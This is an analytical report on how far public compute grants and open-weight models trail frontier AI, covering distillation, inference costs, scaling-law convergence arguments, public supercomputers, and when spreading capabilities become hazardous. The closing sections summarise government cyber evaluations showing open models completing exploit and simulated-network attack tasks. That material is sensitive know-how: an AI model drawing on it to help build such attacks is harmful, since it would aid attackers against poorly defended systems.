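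Ho guessed that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. He expected bigger savings for a developer who cares about only a few abilities. He also doubted that distillation alone can teach a model to reason well in many settings, because that usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

A public project faces a much larger compute shortfall than the one Ho studied, since a frontier run uses about 550 times the compute of the largest standard British grant. If distillation cut the compute needed fivefold, then at an efficiency gain of 3× a year it would shorten the lag of training from scratch by seven months, to about 1.7 years. The project would do far better to download a model that a company has already distilled.

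### What an allocation adds to a downloaded model

An allocation is easily large enough to adapt a model. DeepSeek's distillation used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on that text once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is around 600 GPU-hours, or a sixteenth of a Gateway grant, though generating the text with R1 takes additional computing time. At the very low rate the EngGPT2 team achieved in post-training, the training would take about 8,500 GPU-hours, which is still within the grant.

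A team with a few thousand GPU-hours could therefore take an open model and train it on worked examples that a stronger open model writes in the team's field. Ho expected the largest savings in this narrow case, so the adapted model might come closer to the frontier on that one task than the general gap suggests. It might even pass closed models trained on little data from the field.

Adapting an open-weight model probably does little for its general ability. The company that released it has already put far more post-training into it than a small grant can buy, and training on a few billion tokens from another open model will mostly give it abilities that some open model already has. Adapting it also takes time, so a project that spends three months on a model six months behind the frontier ends with one nine months behind, except for any gains in the field it was adapted for.

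A larger grant is enough for reinforcement learning and for work on larger models, but size is a serious constraint for the largest ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. The GH200 chips in Isambard-AI have 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, so storing one copy takes at least 30 of them. A Gateway grant could keep 30 chips running for two weeks. Training the model further needs several times more memory than running it, so most small grants are only enough to use the best open models.

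Smaller models need fewer chips but lag further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A project with a Gateway grant can choose between a model a few months behind that needs 30 chips and one about a year behind that needs a single chip. On one chip, 10,000 hours would last more than a year, well past the grant's three-month deadline.

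### The cost of running a model

The cost of running a model limits a project separately from the cost of training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used per-token prices to track the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, then fitted a line to the logarithm of that cost against date, holding the score constant. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given level of performance fell by 5× to 10× a year among the models that offered the most performance for their price.

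Counting whole benchmark runs matters because reasoning models can have lower token prices and still cost more to run, since they write many more tokens. Earlier studies of token prices found much faster declines, some as high as 1,000× a year. Prices also fell unevenly, by 31× a year for the highest scores on a set of graduate-level science questions but only 1.7× for the lowest.

A grant holder doesn't benefit from the full 5× to 10× fall in price, because part of it came from competing companies accepting thinner margins, which doesn't help a project that uses allocated GPU-hours. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the technical part by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can host, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a fall of about 3× a year. A project with the same number of hours on the same chips can therefore run a model of fixed ability about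 three times as much each year as the year before.

Meanwhile, the newest models are getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier-level models on these benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, had about a trillion parameters, and K3 had nearly three times as many a year later. A project that always uses the latest open model needs a larger allocation every year to do the same number of tasks.

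Open models are still good value below the very top. In November 2025, most of the best low- and mid-priced options on the science questions were open models, while closed models achieved most of the highest scores. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

### Dependence on a few companies

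The lag is only months because some companies keep giving away models that cost them millions of dollars, and their policies change. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next models closed, though it then said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. By contrast, Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese company Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success.

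Companies that are short of chips have a commercial reason to publish weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). With the weights public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, so it reaches more users than Moonshot could serve alone. Moonshot would have less reason to publish weights if it had enough chips to serve everyone itself.

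Governments could also intervene. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A large American developer resumed releasing open weights in the same period.

If every Chinese company stopped publishing weights, the lag would roughly double to six months. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

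If everyone stopped releasing open-weight models, the lag for projects that start from them would grow by a month every month. A project with the largest standard British grant would still do better with the last open model for about two years, until it could train an equally capable model from scratch. This estimate overstates what the project could train from scratch, because such projects rely on methods that the makers of open models publish.

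Downloading an open-weight model also doesn't help researchers who need to know how training shaped it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The Swiss team behind Apertus published the model's training data and code along with its weights, but Apertus was further behind the frontier than the best Chinese models. For this kind of research, the relevant lag is still the one for models trained from scratch.

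### Models that companies have not released

All of these figures compare published models, but the leading companies hold stronger unpublished ones. Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that this makes the measured gap too small. A company may hold a model back for safety testing or commercial reasons, and the lag is counted only from the date the public can use it.

Cloutier and colleagues give some idea of the size of the error. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues assumed that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable, the public version. Adding 114 days to Epoch's average of four months gives a lag of nearly eight months. That is an upper figure, because Moonshot and Z.ai also take some time to publish a model after finishing it. The correction should be the difference between the two delays,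 which nobody outside the companies knows.

The delay matters less to a project that only aims to match what others can use, since nobody outside the company has the unreleased model. It matters more for distillation. If companies kept their strongest models private, or sold access only to selected customers, the makers of open models would lose the best models to distill from, and open models would fall further behind even the frontier that the public can see.

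## Is the lag shrinking?

For projects that train a model from scratch, the lag is growing, probably by three to seven months a year. Public machines are getting faster, but the compute behind frontier models is growing more quickly. A project that starts from an open-weight model stays some months behind, depending on what companies publish. A longer lag does not always mean a wider gap in ability. On a test with a maximum score, a project with a small budget can fall further behind in time while its model's score nearly catches up.

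### The yearly change in the lag

In the formula for the lag, ln(*F*/*A*) / ln(*c* × *e*), frontier compute *F* grows by a factor *c* each year. If the allocation *A* grows by a factor *p*, the ratio *F*/*A* grows by *c*/*p*, and the lag changes each year by

ln(*c*/*p*) / ln(*c* × *e*)

As long as the rates hold steady, whether the lag grows depends only on *c* and *p*. If allocations grew as fast as frontier compute, *c*/*p* would be 1, its logarithm would be zero, and the lag would stay the same. If allocations grow more slowly, the lag lengthens.

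Efficiency gains that everyone shares do not change the ratio between a grant holder's budget and a leading company's, because they help both equally. A higher *e* only means more progress each year, so the same ratio corresponds to a lag of fewer years.

Suppose a programme keeps the same machine and grants the same hours every year, so that *p* is 1. With *c* = 5 and *e* = 3, the lag grows by ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59 years each year. The project therefore advances about as far in a year as the frontier does in five months.

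A programme with a fixed budget does better, because it can buy faster chips for the same money. With *p* = 1.49, the recent yearly growth in chip performance per dollar, the lag grows by 0.45 years per year. The table adds a third growth rate, 1.8× a year, which is close to what public programmes have achieved. It also includes a slower growth rate for frontier compute, because GPT-4's size suggests the frontier may have grown only 2.8× a year since 2023.

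| Yearly growth of the allocation | *c* = 5, *e* = 3 | *c* = 5, *e* = 10 | *c* = 2.8, *e* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same machine, same hours) | +0.59 years | +0.41 years | +0.48 years |
| 1.49× (fixed budget, newer chips) | +0.45 years | +0.31 years | +0.30 years |
| 1.8× (recent public growth) | +0.38 years | +0.26 years | +0.21 years |
| Same as the frontier | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest standard British grant is now about 2.3 years behind the frontier at *c* = 5 and *e* = 3. By December 2030 the lag would widen to 4.7 years on an unchanged machine, 4.1 years on a fixed budget, and 3.8 years if the grant grew 1.8× a year.

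Governments buy supercomputers every few years, so public computing capacity grows in steps. If a programme replaced its machine after five years with one 7.3 times as fast, which is what a fixed budget would buy, the lag would grow by three years and then drop by nine months when the new machine opened. A researcher who applied just after an upgrade could easily mistake that drop for a sign that the public sector was catching up.

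### New public machines

Britain has published a target that can be put directly into the formula. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits more than £1 billion to expanding the AI Research Resource from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. (One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second.) That is a twentyfold rise over five years, or 1.8× a year, whereas a fixed budget would buy a 7.3-fold rise over the same five years.

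Frontier training compute would grow much faster, 3,125-fold over the same five years at 5× a year. To hold the lag constant, Britain would need about 65,000 exaFLOPS by 2030, more than 150 times its target. The roadmap itself forecasts even faster growth, with demand for compute at the frontier of AI rising 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If Britain met its target, this forecast came true and efficiency improved 3× a year, British allocations that grew in step with the programme would fall another 2.1 years behind.

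The target may also overstate the programme's computing power, because the roadmap's explanation of "AI exaFLOPS" omits the precision of the arithmetic. If Isambard-AI supplied nearly all of the 21 exaFLOPS, each of its chips would have to perform almost 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about four times an H100's peak speed in 16-bit training arithmetic.

Comparisons between machines depend heavily on the arithmetic precision used to measure their speed. Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin, opened to early users in November 2026 with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) lists its speed as 20 AI exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic or 80 in 4-bit. The 4-bit figure is almost four times the 21 listed for Britain's Isambard-AI. But Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip of this kind as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Horizon has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents,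 less than twice as many as Isambard-AI.

Horizon is the fastest university supercomputer in the United States and the National Science Foundation's largest ever investment in computing infrastructure. Colossus 2 has about 150 times Horizon's capacity.

Several other public machines have opened or moved closer to opening since the middle of 2026:

- Georgia Tech opened Nexus, which the National Science Foundation helped to fund, to researchers across the United States in October (Georgia Tech (2026)).
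- Oak Ridge National Laboratory has brought Lux into service. It is the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, as Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reports.
- Two new European machines, Daedalus and Arrhenius, entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in June at 31st and 42nd place (EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026)).
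- Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale machine after JUPITER, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).
- Britain's next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, is also due in 2027. In September 2026 a minister signed the steel beam that completed the frame of its building (EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026)).

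In January 2026, the government promised to make the AI Research Resource's Cambridge site six times more powerful (UK government, 2026). It has since announced a further £750 million machine and is still choosing a site to host it.

Supercomputers that are not upgraded fall behind even other supercomputers. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place in the TOP500 between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn, the old Cambridge machine, fell from 92nd to 117th, as Salmon notes. The ranking measures speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for simulation but hardly at all for AI training, so it is only a rough sign of ageing.

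### Public and private capacity

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of public-sector AI supercomputers has grown 1.8× a year, about the same rate as Britain's target, while private capacity has grown 2.7× a year. It also estimates that the private share of the world's total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The change in share implies that the ratio of private to public capacity grew sixfold over those six years, while the growth rates imply elevenfold, but the public share is falling either way.

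The difference is larger at the top of the range. In May 2025, the largest known public AI supercomputer, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's original Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*.

Total public capacity is growing faster than the amount one project can expect, because more projects are applying. Salmon reports a Technopolis forecast that British demand for AI computing will rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, roughly doubling every year. The starting figure is hard to believe, because Technopolis attributes about 15% of current demand to national programmes, and 15% of 33 billion hours is over a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. But if the growth rate is roughly right, demand will rise slightly faster than capacity, which is planned to grow 1.8× a year.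 Programmes would then have to shrink the average grant or reject more applicants.

### The largest grant

The maximum grant may grow faster than capacity, because a programme can raise its ceiling without buying chips. Britain's AI for Science call, which closed in December 2025 according to a listing by fundsforNGOs, offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours. The *AI open access call* of summer 2026 raised the ceiling to 1.4 million. A 40% rise in about seven months is equivalent to 1.8× a year, the same as the growth in capacity, but two calls are too few to establish a trend. Winners of the earlier call had to use their hours within six months, while some of the later projects may take twelve. A million hours over six months would use more chips at once than 1.4 million over a year.

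The European Union's allocations have grown faster. In 2024 the winners of its Large AI Challenge received an average of 2 million GPU-hours each, on older chips. In December 2025 it granted over 10 million GPU-hours on four machines to OpenEuroLLM (2025), a consortium building open language models for European languages. That is at least a fivefold rise in less than two years, or more than 2.2× a year. The rise in computing power was probably larger, because one of the four machines, JUPITER, has much faster chips.

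A programme can't keep raising its ceiling by giving a project a larger share of a machine, because the share can't exceed the whole machine. The largest standard British grant is about 3% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Giving one project the whole machine for a year would multiply the grant by 34 and shorten the project's lag by 1.3 years at *c* = 5 and *e* = 3. On a fixed budget, the ordinary growth of the lag would cancel that gain in about three years, and the project's share could not be increased again.

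The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers a prize of up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year, which is far less compute than a frontier training run uses. JUPITER's part of the prize would supply about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a frontier run uses about 145 times as much. The other EuroHPC machines would not add nearly enough to make up the difference. Officials sometimes describe these awards as if they closed the gap. Portugal's science foundation, FCT, wrote that the prize guarantees technical conditions comparable to those behind the world's most advanced models.

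### Why small budgets might converge

The opposite prediction comes from a group at MIT. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on a small, fixed budget ("meek" models) will end up almost as good as the best ones. They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates training compute *C* to loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next token:

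*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. Ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of the remaining error, so returns diminish steeply at large budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every new model. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8× a year. The fixed budget's effective compute therefore grows 3.9× a year, and the growing budget's 14×. After *t* years the difference in loss is

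Δ*L* = *A*[(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ)ᵗ*C*₀]^(−α) − *A*[(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ*g*ᵢ)ᵗ*C*₀]^(−α)

where *g*ₐ, *g*ₕ and *g*ᵢ are the growth factors for algorithms, hardware and investment, *C*₀ is the starting compute, *A* is 1070 and α is 0.155. Both terms decay towards zero, the big spender's faster. So the gap opens, reaches a maximum and closes again. Setting the derivative to zero gives the date of the maximum, which they call the inflection point:

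*t** = [1 / (α ln *g*ᵢ)] × ln[ln(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ*g*ᵢ) / ln(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ)]

With their numbers, a fixed budget of any size reaches its greatest disadvantage 3.3 years after it was last enough for a state-of-the-art model, because the starting budget does not appear in the formula.

The lag can be calculated from the same assumptions. It grows by 0.48 years per year throughout.

| Years since the budgets were equal | Gap in training loss | Lag |
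|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | 0.20 (maximum) | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

After twenty years the small developer is almost a decade behind, and its model predicts text almost as well as the best one.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gap between public grants and the frontier has already peaked. A Gateway grant is worth about $30,000, roughly what it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019, and they estimate that the gap for a budget of that size was largest in the early to mid 2020s. The largest standard British grant supplies 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than PaLM used in April 2022, so on their assumptions its disadvantage in training loss peaked around late 2025.

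The timing of the largest gap in loss depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older law's exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after about ten years. The growth rate of the big spender's investment matters much less. In one variant, that growth slows or stops after five years, and the gap hardly changes because by then extra compute reduces loss very little.

A small gap in loss may still be a real difference. The paper uses an existing statistical test to estimate how many tokens an ideal observer must read to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens at the maximum gap and about 220, less than a page, after twenty years. People are much worse at this, but on this measure the two models never become indistinguishable.

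Small differences in accuracy per step also become large differences in success on long tasks. If a task has five steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 95% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds 77% of the time. Consistent with this, Gundlach and colleagues find that the bigger spender's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps.

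Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best models overall and the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly. But that comparison uses the price of running models, which falls much faster than the cost of training them. When they used parameter counts as a stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. It was also widest in 2023 and 2024, whereas the theory predicted a peak around 2027 for models of that size. They are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning, where a model no longer imitates a fixed body of human text.

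### Measures with and without a ceiling

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026), an overlapping team, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, worked out when the argument holds. They consider any measure of performance *P*(*C*) that rises smoothly with effective compute, and compare a developer whose effective compute grows by a factor *b* each year with one whose effective compute grows by a smaller factor *a*. The measure is "meek" if the difference *P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) goes to zero over time, whatever *a*, *b* and *C*₀ are, and "mighty" otherwise.

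Every measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score on a benchmark, is provably meek, meaning that the gap between two developers eventually closes as both approach the limit.

A measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof needs a mild condition on how regularly the measure grows.) If the leading developer's compute multiplies by *b* every year, its logarithm after *t* years is about *t* log *b*, and the logarithm of that is log *t* + log log *b*. Subtracting the same expression for the small developer, whose compute multiplies by *a* every year, cancels the log *t* and leaves a constant, log(log *b* / log *a*). The small developer therefore stays the same distance behind on a measure that grows exactly like log log *C*, and falls further behind on one that grows faster, such as log *C*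 or any positive power of *C*.

The function log log *C* grows without limit, but very slowly. If compute *C* rose from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, log log *C* would rise by only 0.69.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate both cases with METR's published time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper assumes that the horizon was one hour in early 2025 and doubles every seven months, and that a fixed-budget developer started level with the frontier at GPT-4 in March 2023. The paper's growth rates imply that this developer moves along the same path at 0.55 times the frontier's speed, so its lag grows by 0.45 years per year. This matches the result for a fixed budget at *c* = 5 and *e* = 3, although the paper's inputs are slightly different.

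The table applies their constants to a one-hour task, where the success rate can't exceed 100%, and to the horizon, which has no maximum.

| Years after GPT-4 | Lag | Success on a one-hour task (frontier / fixed budget) | Time horizon (frontier / fixed budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 years | 51% / 29% | 1.1 hours / 22 minutes |
| 5 | 2.3 years | 96% / 69% | 37 hours / 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 4.5 years | 100% / 97% | 14,000 hours / 67 hours |

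On the one-hour task, the gap between the frontier model and the fixed-budget model widens from 22 percentage points to 26, then narrows to 3. Over the same period, the frontier model's horizon grows from 3 times the fixed-budget model's to more than 200 times.

Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylised estimates, and the later rows extrapolate very far from a short trend. Progress has also been faster than they assumed. METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The fixed-budget developer in the example also has much more compute than a grant holder, since GPT-4 took about twelve times the compute of the largest standard British grant.

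The same gap in ability can look small or large depending on how it is measured. On a benchmark, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute under the Chinchilla law. With the growth rates above, the frontier halves its errors every 1.8 years and the fixed budget every 3.4 years. If both started with 20% of answers wrong, after ten years the frontier model would get 0.5% wrong and the fixed-budget model 2.5%. That is a difference of two percentage points on an exam, but a process that stops at every error would stop a fifth as often with the frontier model, and the frontier's relative advantage would still be growing.

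Chess engines can keep improving against each other over many orders of magnitude of compute, but a cheap smartphone already beats every human player. A larger computer therefore doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people.

### Falling behind in years, catching up on a test

The formula for the lag and the MIT theory are both right because they describe different things. The lag depends on the logarithm of a compute ratio that keeps growing, which makes it what Fogelson and colleagues call a "mighty" measure. It does not measure how much models have improved since the matching frontier model, and on a given test that improvement may be very small. Two models five years apart can both score close to 100% on an easy test and still differ greatly in the length of project they can finish.

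Which measure matters depends on the purpose. The growing lag is a loss for a university group that wants to study the behaviour of the strongest systems, because it needs models near the frontier. The lag will matter less each year to a hospital that wants a model to summarise notes accurately.

A hazard can depend on a fixed skill in the same way. Fogelson and colleagues give examples such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, or guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes some level, the important date is when a small budget reaches that level, however far the frontier has moved by then. An allocation's effective compute grows by a factor of *p* × *e* each year, or about 4.5 with *p* = 1.49 and *e* = 3, whether or not the leading companies keep advancing. The lag can therefore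 grow every year while the allocation gets closer to the hazardous level.

Other hazards have no fixed level. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can reach, the speed of the attack and the ability to adapt to an active defender. In these cases, whoever has the most compute may keep the advantage.

They similarly conclude that export controls on chips can preserve an advantage over a rival in abilities that have no ceiling, but only delay the rival in abilities that have one, provided that its hardware and methods keep improving at all.

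### What could change the trend

These calculations assume that growth rates are steady and that new methods reach everyone. If public projects get an efficiency gain of only *e′* while the leaders get *e*, the lag grows each year by 1 − ln(*p* × *e′*) / ln(*c* × *e*). The fraction is the allocation's rate of improvement divided by the frontier's rate when it passed the same point.

Because of that last detail, some changes would affect the lag only after a delay. The largest standard British grant can now reproduce models from 2024. If leading companies slowed their spending today, the grant holder's lag would keep growing at the old rate for roughly four years, until the grant could reproduce the models of late 2026. The table shows how different changes would affect that grant's lag, starting from *c* = 5, *e* = 3 and an allocation that grows 1.8× a year.

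| Change from today | Yearly change in lag until the grant matches today's frontier | Yearly change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.38 years | +0.38 years |
| Public projects get only 2× of the leaders' 3× efficiency gain | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| Efficiency gain rises to 10× for everyone | −0.07 | +0.26 |
| Efficiency gain rises to 10× for leaders only | +0.38 | +0.57 |
| Frontier compute grows 2.5× a year | +0.38 | +0.16 |
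| Frontier compute stops growing | +0.38 | −0.54 |

Secrecy immediately makes the lag grow faster, because a project loses improvements it would otherwise have had. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, and that proprietary data or unpublished methods could slow small developers substantially. Small budgets would still converge with the frontier on measures that have a ceiling, as long as some progress kept reaching them. With no shared progress and no new hardware, an allocation would stay at one level and its lag would grow by a year every year.

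Methods that help large runs more than small ones have a similar effect. Fogelson and colleagues treat them as faster growth in frontier investment.

AI systems that speed up research inside leading companies could shorten or lengthen the lag. If they raised the efficiency gain to 10× a year and the methods spread, grant holders would benefit immediately while still trying to match older models that had improved at the old pace. Their lag would shrink slightly for about two years, then grow again, but more slowly than now. If the companies kept the methods to themselves, the lag would eventually grow by almost seven months a year. They would have more reason to keep these methods secret than ordinary ones, because each improvement would help produce the next. But public projects can use released AI models in their own research, which would spread some of the benefit even if the methods stayed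 private.

Of the changes in the table, only a slowdown in private spending could permanently stop the lag from growing. For that to happen, frontier compute would have to grow no faster than allocations do, about 1.8× a year. Fogelson and colleagues note that companies can keep raising investment exponentially only if revenue keeps pace, as it had so far.

There are already signs that growth at 5× a year cannot last. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The largest known data centre today has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028, or growth of about 2.2× a year. Companies can raise training compute faster than that by giving one run a larger share of their chips or training for longer, but both have limits. Epoch AI nevertheless expects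 present trends to continue through 2030. If frontier compute slowed to the 2.5× growth of chip sales and public allocations kept growing 1.8× a year, the lag would still grow by about two months a year.

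## When does a once-frontier capability become hazardous in many hands?

A capability that only the leading companies once had becomes hazardous when many people can use it before adequate defences are in place. For cyberattacks on poorly maintained systems, this has probably already happened. Open-weight models from the summer of 2026 can build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) largely by themselves. The evidence on biology is harder to interpret, because leading models outscore experts on written tests but seem to help novices in a real laboratory much less than those scores suggest.

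### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues illustrate how dangerous capabilities spread with three hypothetical developers: a company that spends heavily on training, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Their budgets stay constant, but better chips and methods let each of them train more capable models over time. At first nobody can train a model with a certain dangerous skill, Capability X. The larger company becomes able to do so first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual.

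The access effect, the falling cost of a fixed level of performance, can quickly put a dangerous capability within reach of individuals and smaller companies. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the performance effect also improves what big spenders can build over the same period, so by the time a smaller company has that capability, big spenders may have a more dangerous one.

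The companies with the most compute therefore tend to encounter a danger first, and they can warn governments and build defences before others catch up. Their lead may help even after models stop improving at a task, because a rich company can run many more copies of a model than an attacker can.

This protection depends on the leader noticing the danger. A model's score on its training task rises smoothly with compute, but a new skill can appear abruptly, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may overlook one until the public is already using the model. The protection also depends on followers having to train their own models. If the leader publishes its weights, or a thief steals them, the smaller company and the individual can have Capability X the same day.

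A lead helps defenders least where attacking is easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even an excellent protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse one. They cite a review of military technologies in which the effect of extra investment varied widely and missiles probably favored the attacker. In a field like that, a defender who is a year ahead learns of threats sooner but may still be unable to stop them. Heim and Pilz therefore want governments to watch for capabilities that favor attackers and prepare ways to delay their spread, including tighter control over access to compute.

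### Conditions for a hazard

Four conditions have to hold together before a spreading capability becomes a serious hazard:

- The harm takes a fixed level of skill, so followers eventually reach it however far ahead the leaders are.
- Enough people can obtain the capability and operate it.
- Nothing else the attacker needs, such as materials or hands-on skill, is hard to get.
- Defences are not yet in place.

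The expected number of successful attacks is roughly *N* × *w* × *s*, where *N* is the number of people who can obtain and operate the capability, *w* is the share of them who would try to do serious harm with it, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack using a given capability, and one attempt in ten would succeed. If only 5,000 employees of leading companies can use the capability, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.0005. If ten million people can use it, the expected number is 1. These figures are invented, but releasing a model's weights openly can multiply the number of people with access by thousands overnight. A bottleneck can offset that increase. If a shortage of laboratory skill cut the success rate from one in ten to one in ten thousand, the expected number of successful attacks among ten million users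 would be 0.001.

The fourth condition depends on whether defenders are ready before the capability spreads. The preparation time, *L* months, is the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability without safeguards. If defenders need *D* months to get ready and *D* is greater than *L*, people are exposed for *D* − *L* months. If *D* is smaller than *L*, the spread of the capability does little harm. For some attacks, *D* may be so long that a few extra months of preparation time make little difference.

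### How far open models trail in cyber skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of the hacking skills of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

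The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI chose these tasks from a larger set of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones. When it reran the full set with 20 times as many tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models.

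The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. The one AISI describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

The table combines AISI's results with two other measurements. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, combined several cyber benchmarks into one score in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. Barry used a cyber version of Epoch AI's capabilities index for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

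| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
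| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's headline range slightly understates how far open models lag behind the frontier. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. For that model, the gap on long attacks is therefore wider than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be somewhat closer to the frontier than the scores suggest.

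It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out between November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat them.

The next open model, China's Kimi K3, trailed the best American models in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target computer runs. The strongest closed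 models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average.

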